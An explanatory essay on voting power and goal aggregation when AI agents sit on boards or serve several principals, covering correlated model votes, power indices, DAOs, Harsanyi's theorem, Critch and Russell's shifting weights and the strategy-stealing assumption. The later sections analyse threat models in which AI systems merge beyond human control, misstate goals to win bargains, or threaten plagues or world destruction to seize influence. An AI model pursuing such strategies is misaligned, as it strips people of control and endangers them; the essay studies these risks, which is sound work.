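The Shapley–Shubik index gives the person 40/61, or about 66%. In a random order, the number of agents before her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and she is decisive in 40 of these 61 cases. The figure is the same if every number of agents in favour, from 0 to 60, is equally likely. Any two agents' votes then have a correlation of 1/3, where 0 means the votes are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The Shapley–Shubik index can thus be read as measuring her power when the agents vote somewhat alike, and the Banzhaf index as measuring it when they vote independently.

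### How alike language models vote

Researchers have recently measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Most of these studies use questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about votes on a budget or a policy change.

Copies of one model come close to voting as a bloc. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item several times, with some randomness in its output. For repeated votes by the same model, the estimated correlation between the tendencies behind the votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes by one model was hardly better than asking it once.

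Different models were less alike, but far from independent. For pairs of openly available models from different families, Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. They excluded pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes are too uniform to give a reliable estimate of the correlation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the correlation between the errors themselves, which tends to be lower than the correlation between underlying tendencies. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared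 with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes.

A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between them. For Kohli's panel, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2, so the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. Larger panels help very little, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r. Sixty agents with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1. Their share of votes in favour varies as much as that of about ten independent voters.

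People are not independent either. Kohli reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on the same kinds of item. The right answer in these tests was also defined as the one most of 100 annotators chose, so a model that disagrees with them on an ambiguous item may not be wrong.

Studies of other kinds of question also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over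 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on only 46 questions and also found shared wrong answers that both sides gave with high confidence.

If all 60 agents on a board are copies of one model with the same instructions, this evidence favours the case in which the person has no power. If the agents all ran on different models, the correlation might be near Kohli's 0.39, which is close to the 1/3 implied by the Shapley–Shubik index. The person might then be decisive in about two thirds of votes, although an average correlation does not determine this exactly. None of the studies supports treating the agents as 60 independent voters.

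Different instructions could make copies of one model less alike, but Kohli gave every model the same standard prompt. If each of the 60 agents acted for a different person or organisation (its principal), the agents might disagree because their principals did. They could still tend to agree on anything their instructions left open.

### What power indices leave out

The Banzhaf index treats votes as coin tosses, which real votes do not resemble. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Francis Tuerlinckx made this objection in 2002, and found that models based on real elections gave different results. The assumption matters a great deal on the board with 60 agents. Suppose the agents decide independently but the proposal is good, so each has a 90% chance of supporting it. The person is then decisive only if at least ten agents vote against it, which happens about 7% of the time. Even agents that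 are not copies of one another can therefore outvote her if they are all competent and want the same thing.

Power indices also cover only the vote on a fixed set of options, and much of the power in a committee is exercised before that vote. Kurz and colleagues describe a hiring committee in which three groups of 6, 5 and 3 members choose among five candidates. If everyone votes sincerely and preferences stay the same, each of five common voting methods elects a different candidate. Whoever picks the method could therefore pick the winner without casting a vote. Before the IMF changed its procedure in 2016, critics complained that the Managing Director was always a European chosen in private negotiations with the United States. Counting votes on the Executive Board would not reveal such negotiations.

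Voting weights also leave out persuasion. An AI agent with a weight of 0 could still change many votes by summarising proposals for the other members, much as the flight director on flight 447 could influence a pilot without moving the controls.

Defenders of the indices reply that the indices describe the voting rules, not the particular voters. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish a priori power, which a voter has because of the rules alone, from actual power, which also depends on what everyone wants. Kurz and colleagues use this distinction to defend their assumption that voters' preferences are independent. They want to know how equal a chance of influence the weights give voters, and do not claim to predict who will influence the next decision. This is a reasonable aim for anyone who has to choose weights and a quota before knowing what the votes will be about.

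Some of the results do not depend on the coin-toss assumption. If the quota in Nassau County had been 16, Oyster Bay could not have changed a result however the other members voted. The three shareholders with 49, 49 and 2 votes have equal power under any assumption that treats them alike. The objection is strongest against intermediate figures, such as 66% of the power.

The reply is weaker if the designers already know that 60 of the voters are copies of one model. This is a lasting fact about who sits on the board, and ignoring it would make the person look all-powerful when she may be powerless. To account for such facts, Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 that voters known to act together be grouped before their power is calculated. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues used his approach for the groups of countries on the IMF's Executive Board. On the mixed board, it treats the 60 copies as one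 voter with 60 votes and correctly gives the person a power of 0. Raising the quota from 51 to 61 would make her agreement necessary for every proposal without changing anyone's weight.

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, describe power in a particular vote using a voter's menu, the set of results she could bring about given how everyone else votes. Her menu contains both yes and no if she is decisive, and only one of them otherwise. They also point out that a citizen without a vote may happen to agree with the majority, which is luck in Dowding's sense. If the copies on the mixed board usually agree with the person, she will usually be satisfied with the results and may not notice that her vote has no effect.

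### AI agents in online organisations

The closest real examples of such a board are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations that keep their rules and records on a blockchain. Most DAOs give members votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Members can often delegate their votes, and a few projects have offered AI agents as delegates.

There is little evidence of how these agents vote. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. Of the 750 with a usable description, ten said their agents took part in governance. These include the voting delegate Governatooorr and the agent-led venture fund ai16z. The survey relied on the projects' own descriptions, so it does not show how many votes the agents cast or whether any vote was decisive.

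Other work is experimental or still at the design stage. *DAO-AI* (2025) had an AI system vote on past proposals from real DAOs, and its votes matched the actual result about 93% of the time. This measures agreement, not power, since a member who always sided with the majority would score 100% even if their vote never decided the outcome. The paper also mentions proposals for personal AI voting agents in Arbitrum, a blockchain network. *QOC DAO* (2025) sets out a three-step plan for a DAO in which AI agents would eventually score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the total would be accepted as the final decision without human approval.

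According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents may hold. Voting power in many DAOs is already far from equal. The paper cites research in which average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters had 76.2% of the voting power. It also cites a study of more than 370 proposals in Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange, in which three to five voters could determine most results.

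Low turnout would favour agents because they can vote every time. If there is no minimum turnout and the owners of only 6.3% of all tokens vote, including an agent with 3.2%, that agent has a majority of the votes cast. An index calculated as if everyone votes would understate the agent's power.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that agents could also make it easier to carry out sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Whether such an attack gains votes depends on how the organisation sets the weights. If each token carries one vote, splitting tokens among several accounts gains no votes. But some DAOs use quadratic voting, which makes a member's votes equal to the square root of their tokens, to limit the influence of the rich. Someone with 100 tokens in one account then has 10 votes, but would have 100 votes if they put one token in each of 100 accounts run by copies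 of the same agent.

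## Can one AI system serve several parties by weighting their goals?

Several parties could share one AI system that decides for all of them, instead of voting on each decision. A family might own a household robot together, or two countries might jointly build one very powerful system. Critch and Russell (2017) discuss both cases in *Servant of Many Masters*. They worry that countries that cannot agree on how a shared system should behave will race to build their own, leaving each less time to make its system safe.

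A shared AI system needs a rule for what to do when the parties it serves want different things. The simplest rule is a weighted sum of their goals, where the system picks the option with the highest weighted total, as in the example of the family choosing a holiday.

### Measuring goals with a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much a party prefers it. The numbers come from the party's choices between gambles. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, so we set the utility of a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. If she would be equally happy with an apple or with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, then an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her.

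The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If Ann's utility is 0.6 for an apple and 0 for a coconut, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 to her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that someone whose preferences meet four conditions will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. However good or bad an outcome is, it must be possible to outweigh a small enough chance of it. The last condition, called independence, is that if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

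### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding utilities together. Applied to a shared AI system, it has three assumptions:

- Each principal's preferences meet the conditions for expected utility.
- So do the system's own rankings of the options.
- If one option is at least as good as another for every principal, the system ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for somebody, the system ranks it higher.

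The third assumption is known as the Pareto condition. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. It then follows that the system ranks options by

U = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ

where U₁ is the first principal's utility and w₁ is a fixed positive weight. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result slightly more generally, as a weighted sum that may also include a constant. The constant makes no difference to which option wins.

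Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. A robot hands out fruit to Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. The robot scores giving each of them a banana as 1 and giving each a coconut as 0. Its score is w for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v for the reverse. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The problem is to find what the robot's score should be for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

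If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, Bob has the worst fruit for certain, and Ann is as happy as she would be with probability a of getting a banana. The Pareto condition then makes this outcome as good as probability a of the outcome that scores w, so it scores a·w. If Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry, the same reasoning gives a score of s·v.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so the robot must rank them equally. If x is the score we are looking for,

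0.5x + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5·a·w + 0.5·s·v

and therefore x = w·a + v·s, a weighted sum of their utilities. If a is 0.6, s is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, the apple and the strawberry score 0.7.

The proof does not determine what w and v should be. The weight w is the value the robot assigns to Ann having the best fruit while Bob has the worst, and somebody has to choose that value.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI system that would serve everyone. It warns that if such a system does anything other than maximise a weighted sum, it may choose an option that is worse for everyone.

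This is a good reason to use a weighted sum if one accepts the assumptions, but the comparison of coin tosses is open to doubt. In one toss, Ann and Bob always do equally well or equally badly, while in the other, one of them always does better. Someone who cares about equality could prefer the first, even though each person's chances are the same in both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several philosophers therefore accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

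Others reject independence, as Peter Diamond did in 1967. Suppose the robot has one banana and one coconut, and Ann and Bob have equal weights. A weighted sum gives the same score to handing Ann the banana and to tossing a coin for it. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer.

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but thought it had little ethical significance, because the utility numbers only represent preferences between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to him in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015). They start from a separate utilitarian ranking that adds up people's utilities when nothing is uncertain, and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then judge outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. Their reply assumes that the separate sum is already meaningful. Sen's objection matters more if someone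 reads the weights as a measure of how much each person's well-being counts than if a household robot's owners only want it to act on their preferences.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

We could have set the utility of Ann's banana at 100 instead of 1, and that of her apple at 60 instead of 0.6. She would make the same choices. But if the weights stayed the same, the robot would give her preferences a hundred times as much importance relative to Bob's as it did before. We can't interpret a weight of 0.5 without knowing the scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can even choose the scales so that every weight is 1.

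One way to put people on a common scale is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. But the result then depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a shared assistant gives Ann and Bob equal weight when planning an outing. If the only options are a concert, which Ann prefers, and a museum, which Bob prefers, each scores 0.5 and they tie.

Somebody then adds a boat trip as a third option. Ann gets seasick, so for her the gap between the museum and the boat is nine times the gap between the concert and the museum. Her rescaled utilities are 1 for the concert, 0.9 for the museum and 0 for the boat. If Bob puts the boat halfway between the other two, the scores are now 0.5 for the concert, 0.95 for the museum and 0.25 for the boat. Adding the boat makes Bob's favorite, the museum, win, even though the boat itself scores lowest.

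Economists often avoid comparing people's utilities directly by measuring benefits in money, but a rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, say that measuring and comparing utilities is a key difficulty in applying utilitarianism, and propose another way to put them on a common scale. A system that added up people's power instead of their utility would also need a common unit.

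### Why a weight is not a share of the result

Even when everyone agrees on the scales, a party's weight can be very different from the share it gets. Suppose two companies share an AI system that divides one unit of computing time between them. The larger company has a weight of 0.51 and the smaller has 0.49. Let x be the larger company's share, so the smaller gets 1 − x.

If each company's utility is linear, every extra minute is worth as much to it as the last. With utilities equal to the shares, the system maximises

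0.51x + 0.49(1 − x) = 0.49 + 0.02x

This rises steadily with x, so the best choice is x = 1, which gives the larger company all the computing time. The company would get no more with a weight of 0.99. If both weights were 0.5, every division would score the same.

The system would not even hold a lottery that gave the smaller company a 49% chance of getting everything. The lottery scores 0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.5002, slightly less than the 0.51 for giving everything to the larger company.

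If utilities are logarithmic, each doubling of a company's time is worth the same to it, so going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 50% to 100%. The system now maximises

0.51·ln(x) + 0.49·ln(1 − x)

At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

0.51/x − 0.49/(1 − x) = 0

0.51(1 − x) = 0.49x

x = 0.51

Each company gets exactly its weight, and the same calculation works for any pair of weights that add up to 1. Between these cases are utilities such as the square root of the share, for which the larger company gets w²/(w² + (1 − w)²) if its weight is w:

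| Larger company's weight | Its share, linear utility | Its share, square-root utility | Its share, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The companies may also have different utility functions. If the larger has linear utility and the smaller has logarithmic utility, the system maximises 0.51(1 − y) + 0.49·ln(y), where y is the smaller company's share. The maximum is at y = 0.49/0.51 ≈ 0.96, so the larger company gets only about 4% despite its greater weight. If there were 100 units to divide instead of one, the smaller company would still get about 0.96 of a unit and the larger would get the other 99.

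Predicting what a party will receive requires knowing how each party's utility changes with what it gets, and knowing how much there is to divide. Parties who want fixed percentages of the computing time would do better to write those percentages into their agreement than to negotiate over weights.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires that the principals agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell show what goes wrong when the principals disagree, using an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice thinks it is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

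If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. Suppose instead that they tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Before they see the cake, they expect

Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27

Both prefer this to an even split. They are in effect betting the cake on the colour. The plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

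A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, cutting it in half scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the colour:

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
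| between 1/3 and 2/3 | each gets half | 20 | 20 |
| above 2/3 | Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

No fixed weight gives both Alice and Bob 27, even at exactly 1/3 and 2/3, where two options tie and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. At 1/3, Alice gets either half the cake or none, so she can expect at most 20. At 2/3, the same is true of Bob.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system has to change the weights as it learns. Each time it observes something, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to the observation. It also uses each principal's beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that principal.

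If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. The whole cake for Alice now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, half each scores 20, and the whole cake for Bob scores 3. The robot gives Alice the whole cake, as the plan requires. If the cake is green, the weights reverse and Bob gets the whole cake.

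When a system runs for a long time, small disagreements can shift most of the weight to one party. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain each day is 60%, Bob thinks it is 40%, and they start with equal weights. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After ten rainy days, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so Alice has 98% of the weight. After six rainy days and four dry ones, she has 69%.

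If the principals agree on the probabilities, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case of Critch and Russell's result.

The calculation resembles how a Bayesian forecaster gives more credence to whichever theory predicts better, but here the more accurate principal also has more of her wishes carried out. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this a little counterintuitive and explains that it follows from Pareto optimality. If the weights did not shift this way, Alice and Bob could find another bet that both wanted to make.

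Whether such a bet is a good idea depends on whose beliefs one uses to judge it. If the real chance of a red cake is p, Alice's expected utility is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). Alice does at least as well as with an even split only if p is at least 2/3, and Bob only if p is at most 1/3. Both conditions cannot hold, so at least one of them is making a mistake by betting. Their utilities add up to 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 for an even split. An outsider who thought the colours equally likely would advise them to split the cake evenly.

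Critch and Russell judge the plan by the principals' own beliefs because the principals must want to share the system. This makes sense for companies or countries that could build their own systems instead. It is a weaker reason when a public authority designs a system for people who have no such choice.

### When a party knows more, or regrets the bargain

The theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the system's policy and of each other's beliefs. Critch and Russell call the assumption about beliefs critical. It requires that Alice know what Bob believes, that Bob know that she knows, and so on. The principals must also have had the chance to learn from each other and still disagree.

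If Alice discovers that Bob has spoken to the baker, she should change her mind about the colour instead of betting against him. Critch suggests she might even trade some of her weight for what he knows. Nobody has to give up a goal to do this, but the division of weights then depends on who has information to trade.

A party may also regret the bargain after losing the bet. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would rather have an even split. Critch and Russell say their result could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals keep to the contract after its bets are settled. Their model leaves out any control the principals still have over the system once it is running.

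That control could remove the benefit of the bet. If the loser can always make the robot cut the cake in half, both get 20 whatever the colour. If only Bob can do this, Alice expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, less than the 20 from an even split, so she should refuse the bet. The promised 27 is available only if neither can interfere or if some institution enforces an agreement they made in advance.

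### How bargaining could set the weights

Critch points out that a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob completely is still Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. Pareto optimality therefore does not determine which weights to use. The parties have to bargain over them, and each will compare the offer with what it could get without a deal.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems of this kind. If d₁ and d₂ are the utilities that two parties would get without an agreement, they should choose the option that maximises

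(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains from agreeing avoids the problem of units. Measuring one party's utility from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the product by 100 for every option, so the best option stays the same.

Suppose that the two companies have square-root utilities and would get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution gives each half of the computing time. Now suppose that the larger company could obtain a quarter of the time by itself, while the smaller still could not obtain any. The larger company's fallback utility is √0.25 = 0.5, so they maximise

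(√x − 0.5) × √(1 − x)

The maximum is at x ≈ 0.71. The larger company's fallback of a quarter raises its share from 50% to 71%.

One can also calculate the weights that would lead a shared system to choose this division. Maximising the product is the same as maximising ln(U₁ − d₁) + ln(U₂ − d₂). A small increase in U₁ raises this sum in proportion to 1/(U₁ − d₁), so each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. The larger company gains √0.71 − 0.5 ≈ 0.34 and the smaller gains √0.29 ≈ 0.54, so their weights are about 0.61 and 0.39. The larger company's stronger position has raised its weight from 0.5 to 0.61.

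With linear utilities, the weights do not determine how the companies split the unit. Suppose the larger company could get 0.3 of a unit without a deal and the smaller 0.1, with the rest going to waste. Nash's solution splits the remaining 0.6 equally, so they get 0.6 and 0.4. Both gain 0.3, so both have a weight of 0.5, and with those weights every division scores the same. The companies would therefore have to write the 60:40 split into the agreement. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another forum post, explains that when parties can compensate each other freely, for example with money, Nash's solution amounts to maximizing the total surplus and dividing it equally. The post also suggests that parties could use weights in the shared goal as a form of payment.

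Nash's solution gives a party more if it has a better fallback, so parties have a reason to lie about their fallbacks. If the larger company falsely claims that it could get a quarter of the time by itself and the smaller believes it, the larger gets 71% instead of 50%. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem. He adds that the parties might misstate their beliefs, and that it is notoriously difficult for people to specify their own utility functions to a machine. The machine would have to learn them in a way that doesn't reward dishonesty.

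### Could powerful AI systems merge?

The principals so far have been people or organisations, but Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, that AI systems could strike the same kind of bargain among themselves. He begins with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires them to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees act in the owners' interests.

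Two AI systems might be able to merge without this drawback. They would build a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. Dai argues that they would only need to check the new system while they built it, which seems easier to him than finding out what code an existing system is running. He concludes that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into one.

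Systems that could not merge might each rewrite their own goals to match the agreed compromise, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they did. Dai thinks this process might stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

His proposal averages the systems' beliefs as well as their goals. Critch and Russell's cake example shows a drawback of this. If Alice and Bob were AI systems with equal weights, the merged system would assign red and green equal probability and cut the cake in half. Each would get 20, although both would have preferred the plan from which each expected 27. Systems with different beliefs might therefore insist on weights that change.

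The parties to a merger would need to check more than the new system's stated goal. Each would want proof that the other had described its real goals, handed over everything it owned and not kept a copy of itself running elsewhere. Inspection would not prevent every trick. Before the negotiations, a system could change itself so that it really would walk away from anything less than 80% of the resources. The other party could then get a worse deal even if it verified those goals perfectly.

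AI systems may also lack goals in a form that they could average. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum discussion, opens with the objection that future systems may have no explicit utility function. Its opening post compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Running a copy of the other system to see how it behaves would also be difficult, for the same reasons that people find it difficult to test AI systems safely.

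A reply in the same discussion says that systems without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. It also predicts that systems that improve themselves will eventually adopt explicit goals, because such goals are easier to protect and make cooperation easier. Systems with simpler values would have an advantage in both, which the reply calls bad news. The argument depends on competition favouring systems that can merge. The objection is about what current inspection methods can do, so it is stronger for the near future than for systems that understand each other much better than people understand them.

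*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an earlier forum post, argues that people would be in a weaker position if AI systems could merge easily. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AI systems would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people's property. Merged systems would not need those laws. The post also argues that a system people can shut down or change could probably not merge with one they cannot, so developers who kept their systems under human control might put them at a disadvantage.

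The weights in the merged system's goal would come from bargaining among the AI systems that took part. People would have no weight of their own, and their interests would count only to the extent that one of those systems already valued them and had enough bargaining power to keep them in the merged goal.

Parties who do not trust each other have alternatives to a merger. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can guarantee themselves at least half by their own valuation. Neither has to reveal a utility function or trust a shared system to represent it correctly. They give up the extra benefit that Alice and Bob expected from their bet, but each keeps some control over the decision.

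## Does a share of resources secure the same share of the future?

Some writers on the long-run future argue that whoever holds a given share of resources now can expect about the same share of influence later. This would limit the harm from unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those people want them to have. The stock example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If unaligned systems held 1% of the world's money, land and computers, and people held the other 99%, then by this argument people could expect about 99% of the influence over the long-run future and would lose very little.

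### Taylor's coalition argument

Jessica Taylor's post *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* contains the mathematical version. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative, always add up to 1, and can depend on a fact that nobody knows. The game must be symmetric, which means if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares too.

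For example, 99 people and one AI system prospect for gold, which lies under either the north hill or the south hill. Everyone who digs on the right hill gets an equal share, and if nobody digs there, all 100 share equally. The AI digs in the north with a probability of 0.7 and in the south with a probability of 0.3. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Each person copies the AI's rule, making a separate random choice with the same probabilities.
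2. All 100 players now follow the same rule in a game that treats them alike, so they all expect the same share, wherever the gold is.
3. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100.
4. The 99 people together expect 99%.

The people need to know how the AI chooses, but they don't need to know where the gold is. The AI must not know where it is either.

If the AI side has several players, the people divide into groups of that size, and each group copies the AI side's strategy. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. In the gold example, k is 100.

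The guarantee goes up in steps because leftover players may not increase their group's share. Suppose five players each pick a number from one to a million, and those who match exactly one other player share the prize. Two AI players secretly agree on a number. The three people can form one pair, but the third person has nobody to match. Each pair gets about half the prize, although the people are 60% of the players. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that even a coalition close to two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half.

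A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone who picks the most popular number shares the prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on one of a thousand numbers, the other 49 can only guess it, and their combined expected share of the prize is at most 0.1%. People who held 49% of the world's resources could not rely on this argument to keep anything.

Taylor also points out that real strategies depend on where a player is. If an AI system buys the power station next to its data centre, a group on another continent cannot copy the purchase. The group would have to work out the general method behind the purchase, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do that.

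### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the premise needed to apply Taylor's result to the real world. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

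Many ways of gathering resources meet this condition. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits to its owners. But copying doesn't always work in both directions. An AI might prefer to cooperate with those who share its values, and people can do the same only if their values are at least as common.

Christiano also explains why resources would matter for so long. He thinks present decisions have little effect on what is possible in the far future, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Those decisions can change when people settle space, but only by decades, a short time on an astronomical scale. Unless they cause extinction, present decisions therefore mostly change the relative weights of different preferences, and controlling resources is one of the main ways for a preference to gain weight.

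Wei Dai objected in the comments that "assumption" was a confusing name, because people might do better to treat it as a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for other arguments. He doesn't think it is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Where copying breaks down

Several of the failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. If every very capable AI system wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paperclips. Institutions could create a similar bias if large organisations worked best when pursuing simple short-term targets. AI systems might also be able to merge their goals, as Dai suggested in 2008. Systems with 1% of the resources could then act as one coalition, while people with the other 99% might fail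 to form 99 equally effective ones.

People also have to stay alive and think clearly. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat back. If an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, an opponent can redirect it by manipulating the owner. The owner could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept that.

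Conflict can destroy resources, whereas Taylor's shares always add up to 1. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. If the majority refuses and the minority carries out the threat with probability p, the majority expects to keep 99(1 − p)% of the original total. Giving in leaves it with 50%, which is more if p is above about 0.49. The majority can't copy the strategy, because it has far more to lose. Refusing might still be wiser if giving in would invite more threats. A reckless minority has a similar advantage when a technology is profitable but might kill everyone.

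Persuasion may favour some values even if nobody uses force. Christiano imagines that people are easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Supporters of the simple ideology could then gain more influence through argument than others could.

Finally, people want things other than long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of the resources uses all of them to gain influence and people use only a tenth of their 99%, the AI contributes 1 of the 10.9 units used for that purpose, or about 9%. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

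### What solving alignment would change

Christiano considers alignment the most important item on his list. If people could build systems that did what they wanted and were as capable as unaligned ones, they could copy strategies too complicated for any human to devise. These systems could also help with several of the other problems, for example by negotiating between groups or warning people about manipulation. If people could not align AI, systems with other goals would control much of people's nominal 99%. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a compromise between people and much more competent AI systems might leave people with almost nothing.

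Christiano points out that a large majority could also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. For example, it could ban engineered plagues rather than make its own, though the ban would work only if the majority found the laboratory in time.

Dai mainly objects that an AI system which defers to people will also defer to their mistakes. Its owner might reject a strategy she doesn't understand, or fail to plan far enough ahead. Christiano answers that the system should act on what she would want after careful thought, such as making money while keeping her in control of the company. This reply works if she would recognise the error and the system can predict her conclusions. It doesn't help if she would still choose to spend her money on something other than influence, and it doesn't remove the minority's threat to destroy the world. Solving alignment would therefore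 remove the largest obstacle and reduce several others, but copying would still sometimes fail.

### How quickly a share can change

If the assumption fails even slightly, one side's resources may grow faster than the other's. Suppose people own 99 units that grow at 3% a year, and an unaligned AI owns 1 unit that grows at 30%. The two are level after t years, where

99 × 1.03ᵗ = 1.30ᵗ

t = ln(99) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 19.7

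| Years | People own | AI owns | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
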